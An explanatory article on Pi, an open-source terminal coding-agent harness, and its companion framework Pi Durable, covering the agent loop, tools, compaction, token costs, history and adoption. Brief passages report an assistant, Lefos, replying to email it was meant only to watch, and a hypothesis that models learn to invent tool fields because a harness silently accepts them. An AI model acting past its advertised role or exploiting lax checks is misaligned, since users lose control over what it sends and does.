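# Pi 1.0 and Pi Durable: Earendil's minimal agent harness

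## What was released in October 2026, and what is an agent harness?

Pi is an open-source agent harness, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code on a computer. Mario Zechner started it, and the company Earendil now develops it. On 1 October 2026, Earendil released Pi 1.0 and an experimental package called Pi Durable. The 1.0 release received more than 1,000 points on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Pi 1.0 is a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and users can change it to suit how they work. Pi Durable is a framework for building applications around agents that run for a long time and can resume after a crash. Both have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Earendil's release announcement, *Pi 1.0* (2026), presents Pi as stable enough for businesses to depend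 on, but gives no such assurance about Pi Durable.

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It is also stateless, meaning it keeps no information from one request to the next (Grootendorst, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, 2026). Anything that looks like memory or action comes from the software around it.

Earendil's *What is a Harness?* (2026) defines an agent harness, broadly, as software that gives an AI model an environment to operate in. A harness generally gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt. It also describes tools to the model, supplies the code behind them, and runs the loop in which the model acts, checks the result and acts again. Most harnesses also translate between their own format and those of different model makers. Earendil emphasizes this translation because users who can switch from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one,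 while keeping the same harness and records, depend less on any one lab.

Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), the post that introduced the package, defines an agent as the model together with its settings and the tools it can call, and the harness as the storage and machinery that run the agent's conversations. Writers often define an agent as a model plus a harness, which Earendil calls simplistic.

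### One turn of the loop

When a programmer asks Pi to fix a failing login test, the model has four tools by default: read, write, edit and bash, which runs any shell command. According to Earendil's *Pi, Minimal and Performant* (2026), the system prompt and tool definitions total less than 1,000 tokens. Tokens, often parts of words, are the units that models read and write and that providers bill for. Models divide text differently, so the count varies. Earendil puts the source code of Pi Durable at about 150,000 tokens for GPT and 250,000 for Claude.

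Pi's first request contains the system prompt, the tool definitions and the transcript, which is the stored record of the conversation and so far holds one message. The provider's server converts this into tokens, and the model generates new tokens until its reply is complete. The reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out an action. Bolin (2026) describes the same two kinds of reply for OpenAI's harness Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

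Here the model's obvious reply is a tool call to run bash with the command that starts the login test. The model cannot run anything itself. Ronacher (2026), drawing on his work on Pi, explains in *Better Models* that a tool call is only text. The model learned in training to write this text in a set format, which the software receiving it reads as an instruction. Pi checks the arguments, runs the command and appends the output to the transcript, in this case an error that points to a line in the login code. It then sends the model the system prompt and the full transcript again, with the call and its result now at the end.

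The second reply contains a tool call to read the login file. The third contains a call to edit it, with the old and new text as arguments, and the fourth contains a call to run the test again. Each time, Pi runs the tool, appends the result to the transcript and resends the whole transcript. On the fifth request, the transcript ends with a passing test, and the model writes the programmer a sentence or two with no tool call, which ends the loop. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to this last reply one turn, so this turn took five requests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a real run from another harness, Qwen Code, that follows the same pattern. A harness normally lets the model choose which tool to call and when, instead of scripting the order of the steps.

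The commands don't have to run on the same machine as Pi. Tools operate in an execution environment, which may be the programmer's laptop, a remote machine, or a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. Ronacher (2026), in *What is Codemode*, calls the harness the brain and the execution environment the hands. The distinction matters for security because sandboxing the execution environment confines the shell commands but not the harness.

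### The growing transcript

Resending the history with every request makes the total number of input tokens grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take up *p* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens of calls and results. The *k*-th request then contains *p* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens, and *n* requests contain *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. If *p* is 1,000 and *a* is 2,000, the twentieth request is 39,000 tokens long and the first twenty total 400,000. Doubling the number of requests to forty quadruples the total to 1.6 million.

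Prompt caching removes much of that expense. A provider can store its processing of the beginning of a request, then reuse it and charge less if the next request begins the same way. Bolin warns that the match has to be exact. If the harness switches models or changes the list of tools mid-conversation, the provider may have to process the history again.

Caching does not free any space in the model's context window, however. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request, counting both the input and the reply. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it within a single turn. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older messages with a summary.

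According to Earendil's *Compaction Reference*, Pi by default compacts the transcript once it comes within 16,384 tokens of the limit, which means above 183,616 tokens for a 200,000-token window. Pi keeps the newest messages, about 20,000 tokens in total, word for word. A model then summarises everything older under set headings, including the goal, progress, key decisions and next steps. The next request contains the system prompt, the summary and the recent messages.

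The full transcript stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it, and the summary leaves out some detail. Pi shortens each tool result to 2,000 characters before requesting the summary, so anything past that point in a long test log reaches the summary only if another message repeats it.

### One model in different harnesses

A harness's developers choose its instructions, the form of its tools, how much of a log to send back to the model, and what to do when the context window fills. The same model can therefore do different work in different harnesses.

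In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness when context space was short. Both ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a window of only 20,480 tokens on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. One configuration kept the whole conversation in the prompt and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window, and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. The first solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the gap nearly closed, which suggests that most of the gain came from not running out of room. Lewis also wrote the harness and set its rules partly through earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

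A tool's input format can cause a model to make mistakes even when the context window has plenty of room. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new one. Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes wrote a correct edit but added a field that does not exist, such as "requireUnique". Pi rejected the call, and the model had to try again. Older Claude models did not make this mistake. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 made it about a fifth of the time. The mistake disappeared when Ronacher turned on Anthropic's strict mode, which apparently stops the model from writing any field outside the tool's definition.

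Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code, its own harness, or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a flatter input structure, and the harness silently discards unexpected fields, so a model that invents a field still completes the task and receives its reward. Outsiders cannot check this hypothesis while both the models and Claude Code remain closed.

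It is harder to say whether such quirks make an agent's work better or worse overall. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two, which coincided with replies being cut off at the output limit; OpenCode does not continue such replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on a set of 45 hard tasks. But on those same tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness unchanged.

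### The seven additions in Pi 1.0

Earendil lists seven things that are new in 1.0:

- Codemode lets the model write a short JavaScript program that makes and combines tool calls inside the harness. It also brings in MCP (the Model Context Protocol, by which outside services offer tools to a harness), image models, and classifier models such as Jev, which return a choice or a score and write no free text.
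- Extensions, the TypeScript programs that add to or change Pi, can now define virtual models: entries in the model list that pass requests on to real models.
- Deferred tool loading lets Pi hold back a tool's definition until the model needs it.
- Cache warming keeps the prompt cache for Anthropic's models ready for the next request.
- Mid-conversation system messages let Pi change the instructions or the tools partway through a conversation.
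- The terminal interface has a new theme.
- Pi now fills the whole terminal window unless the user sets it otherwise.

Some of this was available to users before 1 October. Earendil's *Changelog* lists Codemode and MCP in version 0.99.2. Earendil had long chosen to leave out MCP, and its *You Said No MCP!* (2026) defended the reversal two days before the release. Version 1.0.0 itself brought the full-screen default, image generation, a leaner Codemode and a number of smaller changes to sign-in and start-up. The number 1.0 is thus more a sign that Pi has settled than a mark of much new code. Earendil says it kept the seven after months of trials in which many more ideas failed.

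### A terminal program and a framework

Pi 1.0 is still designed for one person at a terminal, directing an agent on a local or remote machine. If the process dies, that person looks at what happened and tells Pi to continue. Developers can also embed Pi in their own software, and Earendil's *Pi Coding Agent*, the project's home page, lists the assistant OpenClaw as an example. But many people wanted features that did not fit Pi's design, including conversations without a set end and agents that several people can steer. Earendil chose to put these in a separate package and keep Pi small.

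Earendil illustrates the difference with a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, where an agent answers questions from anyone. Somebody asks why a deployment failed, and a colleague opens a thread under the agent's answer. In Pi Durable, the channel can be one conversation and the thread another that branches off from it, with the earlier messages still available. Both run at the same time without holding each other up. Because no one person is there to restart the agent, the harness records the agent's progress in a checkpoint at every step, and a new process can carry on from it.

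Developers must build their own application on Pi Durable, choosing its storage, tools and execution environment. That application may be a coding agent, but Pi Durable is not meant to replace Pi. The two projects share code, including the library that connects them to model providers, and Earendil intends to bring whatever proves useful in Pi Durable back into Pi.

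## Where did Pi come from, and how widely is it used?

Mario Zechner, the Austrian programmer who created the game development toolkit libGDX, wrote Pi in 2025 for his own use. Earendil, a company co-founded by Armin Ronacher, took Pi on in the spring of 2026. By then, OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on Pi's code, had made Pi widely known.

### A harness for one programmer

In April 2025 Peter Steinberger, a friend of both Zechner and Ronacher, was telling everyone he could that coding agents had started to work. Zechner and Ronacher were sceptical, but each bought a Claude Code subscription, and in May the three built a small program together. Claude Code became Zechner's main tool, but by November he was tired of it. He explained why in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025).

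Claude Code had been basic in April, which suited him, but it had since grown so much that he estimated he had no use for 80% of it. Its display also flickered, and Anthropic changed the system prompt and tools with every release, which altered the model's behaviour and broke his routines.

He also wanted more control over what the model receives. After building several agents, Zechner had concluded that a model writes better code when the programmer decides exactly what goes into each request, but the harnesses he knew added text without showing it to the user. He wanted to inspect every exchange, process stored sessions with his own scripts, and put different interfaces on the same core. He was also annoyed that tool calls often failed in other harnesses when he used models he hosted himself.

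Zechner wrote four packages: a library that talks to the model providers, the agent loop, a toolkit for drawing in the terminal, and the coding agent that combines them. Other developers could use the library and the loop without the terminal program, as OpenClaw's developer soon did. Zechner's rule was to build only what he needed himself. Pi had no plan mode, in which an agent proposes its steps before changing any files, and no MCP, which he thought filled the context window with tool descriptions. It also lacked compaction at first, and he reported that he had not missed it. He chose a display that scrolls like ordinary terminal output, whereas Pi 1.0 fills the window by default.

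He warned readers that he tends to be "dictatorial" about contributions and urged anyone who disagreed to fork Pi (copy the code and develop it separately). He also joked that the name was impossible to search for, so there would be no users and no bug reports.

### OpenClaw makes Pi known

Steinberger then built OpenClaw on top of Pi. OpenClaw is an assistant that people message through a chat app, and it writes and runs code to carry out their requests. It has had several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, and spread very fast in the last week of January 2026.

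On 31 January, Ronacher (2026) explained in *Pi* that Steinberger had assembled OpenClaw from Pi's components, which most people who tried OpenClaw had no reason to know. He added that Pi was now almost the only coding agent he used. He praised its reliability and low memory use, and above all the ability to ask Pi to write its own extensions. But Ronacher was hardly a neutral reviewer, because he was a friend of both developers, and he and his co-founder had been trying to recruit Zechner since the previous September.

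Investors and large companies who could not reach Steinberger now called Zechner. Zechner (2026) recalls in *I've sold out* that he spent two months on three to five calls a day, and that some callers sent job offers or proposed investment terms. He had thought of Pi as a small project with no commercial value. He now wanted to take it further with a team, but not as the head of a start-up. His four-year-old son had cried a lot during those two months because Zechner was not there. He also expected that a company with investors and nothing to sell but Pi would be pushed into the kind of decision that had ruined one of his earlier projects.

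That project was RoboVM, which let programmers run Java code on iPhones. Its core was open source, and the company behind it sold a debugger and other additions. The owners, including Zechner, who held only a minority share, sold RoboVM to Xamarin, which closed the source code. Microsoft then bought Xamarin and shut RoboVM down. Zechner had to write the post telling users that the open version was discontinued. Within days, libGDX contributors had forked the last open version and had games compiling again, and libGDX still depends on that fork for iPhones.

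### The move to Earendil

In February 2026 Ronacher and his co-founder made Zechner an offer, and on 8 April Zechner announced that he was joining Earendil and bringing Pi with him. He had already invested a small amount of money in the company and tested early versions of its email assistant.

Earendil now owns Pi, including the trademark on its name and logo. Zechner is a shareholder and decides on Pi's direction together with the two founders. Outside contributors still don't have to sign an agreement before submitting code. Since the move, Zechner has continued to take "OSS vacations", during which he holds back issues and pull requests, because so many people submit agent-written code that nobody thought about.

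The code followed a month later, on 7 May 2026, when Earendil moved the repository from Zechner's personal account to its own, earendil-works. It began publishing the packages under that name with version 0.74.0. The command, settings and stored sessions did not change. Some users had to run the updater twice, first to reach version 0.73.1, the last under Zechner's name, and then to move to a later one. Earendil marked the old packages as deprecated but left them available so that software relying on an old version would still install.

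### What Earendil is and how it makes money

Ronacher, known for the Python web framework Flask, founded Earendil in 2025 with Colin Daymond Hanna, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Earendil*, last checked in August 2026. Hanna is from San Francisco and used to work in finance. The two met in Vienna and live there.

They set Earendil up as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as profit. In *Colin and Earendil*, Ronacher (2026) says the charter's aims are to craft software and open protocols, strengthen human agency, "bridge division and ignorance", and cultivate lasting joy and understanding. These aims are too broad for an outsider to judge whether the company meets them. Zechner, who contributed a little to the charter, agrees with the cynics that charters are worth nothing, but says he joined because he trusts the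 people.

Earendil built Lefos, an assistant that runs on Pi, for people who are not programmers. It works through email and the messaging app Telegram. Users can copy it into a conversation with colleagues, have it translate or edit a draft, or ask it to do tasks on a schedule. With access to a Google account, it can also create documents and calendar invitations. Ronacher (2026), in *Mario and Earendil*, presents it as an attempt to help people communicate with more care rather than produce more forgettable text.

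Lefos fell short of that in an outside test in April 2026. Gareth Dwyer, who runs a software-writing business and uses Pi daily, tried an early test version. *I love AI personal assistants but objectively they're still terrible* reports that Lefos set reminders correctly and refused his request, sent from another address, to add a $10 million bonus to a contract. But it replied to an email on which he had only copied it in, although Earendil advertised that it would listen quietly, and it once called him by another person's name. Dwyer used about 7,000 credits on some ten email threads. At that rate, the cheapest plan, which gave 15,000 credits for $19 a month, would cover about twenty threads a month.

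Radius is aimed at Pi's own users. It is a gateway that passes requests from Pi to one of several companies that run the chosen model. According to the Pi add-on's page (Earendil, 2026), users can prefer or require a particular company, or leave the choice to an automatic router. The add-on also gives the model tools for searching the web and reading pages, which Pi does not have by default. These tools work with models from other providers too, but only for people signed in to Radius. In August 2026 the add-on had 1,475 downloads a month. That is far smaller than the number of people Earendil counts as Pi users, and one person can account for several downloads.

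Pi brings in no money directly. The company has early-stage investors and sells Lefos subscriptions, and it plans to charge for additions to Pi. When he joined, Zechner divided the future software into tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Pi itself | MIT licence, "forever" |
| Fair Source | Some later commercial features | Free to use, with the source published; fully open source after a set period |
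| Proprietary | Features for large companies, and cloud services | Source not published; meant to pay for the other two |

Nothing in the lower two rows existed in April 2026, and AI Engineer still described them as planned in August.

The plan resembles RoboVM's, with an open core and paid additions, so the promise to keep the core open "forever" is the important part. Zechner calls the core's MIT licence non-negotiable. The licence already covers the code Earendil has released, but for later versions people have only the company's promise. Zechner's answer is that people can fork the code, and the libGDX contributors showed with RoboVM that a fork can work when enough capable people need the software.

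### Two discussions on Hacker News

Product Impossible's *Top Tools from Sep 28* (2026), a weekly digest of new software, recorded 1,680 points, or user votes, for Pi 1.0 on Hacker News by 5 October. It listed Pi first, ahead of Strata, a program for running a large open model on a gaming PC, which had 685 points. The list includes only selected product launches, so it does not show how Pi ranked on Hacker News itself.

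Pi had drawn far less attention in February 2026, when the user kristianpaul posted *Pi*, a link to the project's home page. The thread had 100 points after two hours, and 180 points and 32 comments after five. It was still gaining points, so dividing 1,680 by 180 would exaggerate the growth. Even so, the 1,680 points suggest that many more programmers had heard of Pi by October, or at least cared about the release.

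The most favorable comments in February came from people who had already built something on Pi. One had written a web interface for it, and another was working on a graphical one. They liked that they could extend the harness without altering its core, and that extensions still felt like part of the program. Another regular user found it well suited to small models because its system prompt is much shorter than those of Claude Code or Codex. Zechner joined the thread as badlogic.

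Several readers could not see why anyone would write a terminal program in JavaScript, a language made for web pages. The best reply was that JavaScript can load new code while a program is running, so an agent can write an extension and try it without restarting the harness. This would be hard to do in a compiled language.

Someone else asked why the lack of a plan mode counted as a feature, since it seemed sensible to settle the details before an agent starts changing files. Others replied that Pi can write its plan to an ordinary file for the user to edit, and that an extension can add a planning mode. The questioner found this interesting and decided to try Pi.

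The safety objection got the weakest answer. By default, Pi runs commands without asking permission, and one commenter said this is why OpenClaw is insecure. The commenter conceded that permission prompts don't solve the problem either, because the user can't be sure the agent will do what it asked to do. The only reply was to put the agent in a sandbox, which is sound advice but leaves the work to the user. Another commenter later asked whether anyone had managed to run Pi fully sandboxed, but nobody answered in the thread's first two hours.

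### How many people use Pi

Earendil said in the 1.0 announcement that "hundreds of thousands" of people use Pi every week. It did not explain how it counts them or whether the figure includes people who use Pi only through OpenClaw. Including them could change the figure a great deal, given how popular OpenClaw became. The claim is plausible for a project this prominent, but Earendil has an interest in reporting a large number.

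Product Impossible counted about 112,000 stars for Pi on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, on 5 October 2026. Anybody can check that figure, but it doesn't measure how many people use Pi. A star is a one-click bookmark that stays until the account holder removes it, so the total includes people who looked at Pi once and never installed it. It also leaves out users who never starred it. Hacker News points are an even weaker measure of use, since people may vote for a link because they found it interesting or wanted to read the argument in the comments.

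None of these numbers measures how much work people do with Pi or whether they keep using it. Two companies that Earendil pointed to in August 2026 give a better idea of what it is for. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, had tested Pi against other harnesses on its own code. Shopify, the online shopping company, had built an extension that lets Pi run repeated experiments to improve a piece of software. AI Engineer credits that extension with improving more than 40 engineering metrics at Shopify. Neither example shows how widely Pi is used within the company.

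Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, uses Pi on a much smaller scale. Willison (2026) quotes a June comment in which Gerganov describes using Pi on his own machines "with everything stripped", a short prompt and the model Qwen3.6-27B. He had used the model almost daily for six weeks, for small maintenance jobs that he called nothing impressive. His setup is close to what Zechner wanted in 2025, when he complained that other harnesses worked badly with self-hosted models.

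### One programmer's reasons for leaving Claude Code

*Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi* (Caleb, 2026), published ten days before the 1.0 release, recounts switching to Pi after more than a year with Claude Code. Caleb describes many small frustrations and no single cause. Claude Code had long ignored AGENTS.md, the file where many other harnesses look for a project's instructions, and used a file named after itself instead. Anthropic announced support for AGENTS.md the day after Caleb decided to leave.

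Another irritation was that Claude Code can read which lines the user has selected in the code editor VS Code, but only in one session at a time. A second session opened while the first was busy had no access to the selection. After installing Pi, Caleb took about 20 minutes to write an extension that handles several sessions at once.

The rest of the complaint closely matches Zechner's from ten months earlier. By Caleb's count, Anthropic had released 244 versions of Claude Code since January, nearly one a day, and more than three quarters of them changed the system prompt or the tool descriptions. The description of the bash tool alone took up almost 3,000 tokens, about three times as many as Pi's system prompt and tool definitions combined. Much of it explained how to use git, a version-control program that Caleb thinks the models already know. Anthropic also kept adding features that Caleb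 did not want, such as teams of agents.

Caleb is one hobbyist who had only just switched from Claude Code to Pi, and the post doesn't compare the work the two harnesses produced. In fairness to Anthropic, Caleb points out that Claude Code came early to a new field and that Pi's developers could learn from its mistakes. Pi needed some fiddling in the first few days before it suited Caleb, and the editor connection worked properly only because Caleb was able and willing to build it.

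## How does Pi work with four tools and a short system prompt?

Of Pi's four default tools, bash does most of the work for which other harnesses have separate tools. Zechner published all four definitions in 2025, and they fit on one page:

- Read returns the contents of a text file or an image. It stops after 2,000 lines of text unless the model asks for a different range.
- Write creates a file, along with any missing folders, or overwrites an existing one.
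- Edit replaces one passage of a file with another. The old text must match the file exactly, down to the spaces.
- Bash runs a shell command in the working directory and returns whatever the command prints, including error messages.

Bash lets the model run any command-line program on the machine. The model can search the project with grep, check its history with git, run the tests or fetch a web page with curl. None of these needs its own tool definition, because models can already use the common commands. For less common jobs, Zechner writes a small program and a README file that explains it. The model reads the README only in sessions where it needs the program, so the README uses no tokens in other sessions.

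Bash can also read and change files, so one tool could be enough. Terminus 2, a harness from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives the model only a terminal session. But Zechner points out that models have been trained on file tools much like Pi's. Exact matching also makes edits safer. If the model gets a line wrong, the edit fails and the model can read the file again, whereas an edit by line number might change the wrong line.

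Pi waits for each bash command to finish and sets no time limit unless the model supplies one, so a development server, which runs until somebody stops it, would hold up the agent. Zechner deliberately left out background commands and instead uses tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running on their own. In his example, Pi uses tmux to run a debugger on a C program that crashes. The user can open the same session and work in the debugger alongside the agent.

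A shell also makes it hard to limit what a model does. Pi therefore has read-only tools for searching and listing files, which are off by default. Users can start Pi with only these and the read tool, so that the agent can look around without changing anything. Pi has eight built-in tools in all, according to Real Python's *Pi*.

### The system prompt and its size

The system prompt Zechner published is about 150 words long. It has two sentences on the model's role, a line on each tool and seven guidelines, one of which is to be concise. It ends with the location of Pi's documentation, which the model should read when a user asks about Pi's features or wants to add a model or theme. Pi appends any AGENTS.md files to the prompt. A user can replace the whole prompt.

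Zechner argued that the leading models don't need 10,000 tokens of explanation, because they have had so much reinforcement learning on coding that they already understand what a coding agent is. He expected readers to find such a short prompt crazy, since a model might work best with the prompt it knows from training. Earendil repeated his argument in August 2026, noting that Anthropic had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. Newer Claude models have had trouble with Pi's edit tool, which suggests that models still work somewhat better in their maker's harness, though more because of how its tools are designed than how long its prompt is.

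The prompt has changed since 2025. Scott Logic (2026), a software consultancy, printed the version in use in May. That version tells the model that it is operating inside Pi and instructs it to use the read tool instead of the shell commands cat and sed. It also asks the model to combine several edits to the same file. This fits the newer form of the edit tool, which takes a list of replacements. According to Earendil's manual page *Extensions*, current versions of Pi build the prompt from sections, so its length depends on which tools are active.

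Despite these changes, Earendil still put the total at under 1,000 tokens in August 2026, two months before version 1.0. Zechner gave the same figure in 2025. The main addition since August is Codemode, which loads only when the user has configured MCP or asked for it, so a plain installation should still be close to the old figure. AGENTS.md files and added tools add to this total.

### What the difference adds up to

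In November 2026, Grootendorst used source code to compare four open-source harnesses: Pi 1.2.0 and recent versions of OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw. Pi is the most minimal of the four. Grootendorst describes the Pi and OpenCode codebases as decently sized, Hermes as bigger, and OpenClaw as "quite hefty", even without plugins. For scale, a teaching harness that Grootendorst co-wrote for a book has about 600 lines.

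Much of the difference comes from what the programs are for. All four can read, edit and run code, but Hermes and OpenClaw are also personal assistants, with chat connections, personal memory and scheduled tasks. OpenClaw supports more than 30 chat channels. More code does not by itself mean a longer prompt, because the model never receives most of that code.

The size of the prompt has to be measured in the requests a harness sends. Systima, a consultancy, recorded the traffic between two harnesses and Anthropic's servers for *Claude Code Sends 4.7x More Tokens Than OpenCode Before Reading Your Prompt* (2026). The Hacker News thread on that test has the rounded counts in its title, *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*.

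*The Harness Tax*, a Portkey company blog post, describes a second test, in which Claude Code used 83,000 tokens and Pi used 8,000 to write a short script that computes Fibonacci numbers. Patel, writing about memory management in agents, reports about 2,600 input tokens per request for Pi, 15,000 for Codex and 27,000 for Claude Code in what appears to be the same test.

The harness resends the fixed part with every request, so a session of 50 requests sends it 50 times. The table leaves out prompt caching and the transcript.

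| Harness | Tokens per request | Source | Over 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | under 1,000 | Earendil | under 50,000 |
| Pi | about 2,600 | Patel | 130,000 |
| OpenCode | about 7,000 | Systima | 350,000 |
| Codex | about 15,000 | Patel | 750,000 |
| Claude Code | about 27,000 | Patel | 1.35 million |
| Claude Code | about 33,000 | Systima | 1.65 million |

So Pi uses at least 220,000 fewer input tokens than OpenCode and 1.2 million fewer than Claude Code. If each user message leads to five requests, as in the login example, Pi reaches these savings after ten messages.

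The two figures for Pi differ, possibly because the higher one is an average that includes the task and earlier tool results. For both Pi and Claude Code, the totals are about three times the figures per request, so each harness probably made about three requests. Portkey also treats Pi and OpenClaw as one harness, although OpenClaw adds a good deal to Pi. The Claude Code figures may be out of date if Anthropic cut the prompt after the tests. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between Pi and Claude Code.

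Whether or not they are cached, Claude Code's 33,000 tokens would fill about a sixth of a 200,000-token context window, while Pi's 1,000 would fill half a percent. In the 20,480-token window that Lewis used for his experiment, 33,000 tokens would not fit. The saving does not necessarily make the finished work cheaper or better, because a harness with a short prompt may need more requests.

### Sessions as trees

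A short prompt leaves more of the context window for the conversation, and Pi gives the user several ways to control what goes into that window. Pi saves each conversation as a session in a single file, organized as a tree rather than the list that most chat programs use. According to Earendil's *Session File Format*, every entry has an ID and records the ID of its parent, usually the entry just before it. If the user goes back to an earlier point and writes something else, the new message gets the same parent as the old one, and the conversation splits into two branches.

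Suppose the agent has spent thirty messages on a wrong theory about the login bug and filled the transcript with useless logs. The user types /tree, selects the message where the work went wrong, rewrites it and sends it again. According to Earendil's *Sessions and Context*, the model receives only the active branch, so the failed attempt no longer takes up space or interferes with the new one. It stays in the file so the user can return to it. Pi can also summarise the abandoned branch and attach the summary to the new one, so the model has a record of what has already failed.

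Two other commands create a separate session. The /fork command starts one from an earlier message, for when an alternative has become a separate piece of work. The /clone command copies the active branch in its current state.

Users can export a session as a web page, or upload it with /share and send someone the link. If the user is signed in to Radius, the upload goes there. Otherwise it goes to a private gist, a page on GitHub for sharing text. Earendil advises checking the session before sharing it, since it can contain command output and file contents.

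### Changing the model or the instructions mid-session

Users can switch models at any point in a session, even to one from a different provider. Zechner found that four interfaces cover almost every provider, and Pi's library translates between them.

The translation is imperfect. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers store this text in different ways. When a user switches from Claude to GPT, Pi turns Claude's reasoning into ordinary text enclosed in tags. Some providers also attach signed data that Pi must send back unchanged with later requests. Zechner calls the result a best effort that works pretty well. The new model also can't use the old model's prompt cache, so switching late in a long session can be expensive.

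A user can also write to the agent while it is working. Pressing Enter sends a steering message, which reaches the model during the run and can redirect it. Pressing Alt+Enter queues a follow-up, which Pi holds until the agent has finished all its work. For example, "Use the test database, not the real one" should be a steering message, while "now update the documentation" can be a follow-up.

Earendil has given two different descriptions of when a steering message arrives. According to Pi's home page, it arrives after the current tool finishes, and Pi skips the remaining tool calls. According to *Using Pi*, part of the manual for version 0.73.1, it arrives only after all the tool calls in the model's current reply have finished. If a reply contains three commands and the second would delete a folder, a steering message sent during the first would prevent the deletion under the home page's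 description, but not under the manual's. Pressing Escape is safer in an emergency because it aborts the run.

### Adding what is missing

Users can extend Pi in four ways, which differ in how much they can change and how many tokens they use.

Extensions can change the most. They run inside Pi and can add tools, commands, keyboard shortcuts, model providers and parts of the display. They can also register code for Pi to run at fixed points in the agent's loop, called events. Before a tool call, for example, an extension can inspect the arguments, change them or block the call. After the call, it can remove a password from the result before the model receives it. Before each request to the model, it can drop messages from the history. Someone who wants Pi to ask permission before running a dangerous command can add that with an extension, and Earendil supplies an example.

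If several extensions respond to the same event, Pi runs them in the order it loaded them, and each can receive the previous one's changes. This lets small extensions work together, but one can also affect another in ways its developer did not foresee. Earendil also warns that an extension that always asks the agent to continue can keep it running in a loop. Extensions have the same access to the computer as Pi itself, so users should install only those they trust.

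A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with tools, for a particular kind of job. The model receives a short description of each skill and loads the rest only when it needs it. A prompt template is a prompt that the user saves in a text file and inserts by typing its name. Themes change the colours and use no tokens.

A Pi package bundles any of these so that other people can install them with one command from the npm registry or a git repository. One package that Earendil shows on the home page runs the 1993 game Doom in the terminal.

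### Pi writes an extension for itself

Most of this would be of little use to people who don't want to write TypeScript, so Earendil encourages them to have Pi write the extension. The demonstration in Earendil's 1.0 announcement follows one extension from request to use. The user wanted a virtual model that plans with Claude Opus, writes the code with GPT, and uses the classifier model Jev to determine when to switch.

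The model can create a Pi extension without a special tool. The system prompt gives the location of the documentation, so the model can use read to learn how extensions work and write to create the file in a folder that Pi checks for extensions. A minimal extension in Earendil's manual is about ten lines long. It exports one function, which Pi calls when it loads the file, to register a command called /hello that displays a greeting. An extension for a virtual model registers an entry in the model list in much the same way.

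The user then types /reload. Pi signals the running extensions to shut down, discards them, and loads the extension files, including the new one. Pi can run TypeScript directly, so the code doesn't need to be compiled first.

In the demonstration, the user next started a new session and chose the new entry, router/auto, from the model list. Claude Opus planned a script. When Jev detected that planning was over, the extension passed the work to GPT 6 Luna, which wrote the script, and the user ran it. The /session command showed the cost for each model.

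Earendil chose this example for a product announcement, so it shows what Pi can do when things go well, but not how often a first attempt works. People outside the company also use this method. Shopify's extension for running repeated experiments began when an engineer asked Pi to create it.

### Should a harness leave out sub-agents and plan mode?

Pi still has no built-in sub-agents or plan mode. A sub-agent is another agent that the main agent starts for part of a task, with its own transcript. Zechner's main objection is that the user cannot see what the sub-agent does. The main agent decides what to tell it and gets back only a result, so when the result is wrong, the user has no full conversation to search for the mistake.

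He accepts that sub-agents save context space, because the files they read stay out of the main transcript. But he thinks needing one to gather information halfway through a task is a sign of poor planning. He would first have the agent gather the information in a separate session and write it to a file, then start the task in a new session with that file. The user can check the file before the agent uses it. He is harsher about running several sub-agents at once to build different features, which he says turns a codebase into "a pile of garbage".

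Another reason for caution is that sub-agents can use up a budget before finishing their work. In the Hacker News thread on Systima's test, a commenter named mcv described giving Claude Code a large task, for which it started seven sub-agents. None had finished when the budget ran out. The same thing happened when mcv tried again five hours later, but a single agent working in sequence had no problem.

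Zechner does use sub-agents for code review. He uses a prompt template to have Pi start another copy of itself through bash, with whichever model he chooses, and report what the copy finds. This works for review because the second agent can judge the code without having read the conversation that produced it.

Zechner thinks plan mode is unnecessary because the user can ask the agent to discuss the problem without changing any files. He left out a built-in to-do list because, in his experience, keeping one up to date confuses models more than it helps. A plan or a to-do list can go in an ordinary file, which later sessions can use too.

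Zechner bases these arguments on his own experience as a programmer and offers no measurements for most of them. His argument against plan mode also has a gap, because a model told not to change files still has the tools to change them. Starting Pi with only the read-only tools prevents this, but Zechner warns that users won't be happy working that way because the agent can't run commands.

He wrote that Pi "does not and will not" support MCP, plan mode, or to-do lists, but it now supports MCP.

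The usual objection to Pi's minimalism is that users have to build or choose what other harnesses include. *Pi Coding Agent Review* recommends Pi to senior developers and teams that build AI tools, but not to someone who wants to install an agent, approve a few safe defaults and stop thinking about it. On this view, the minimalism is useful only to people who value the control it gives them.

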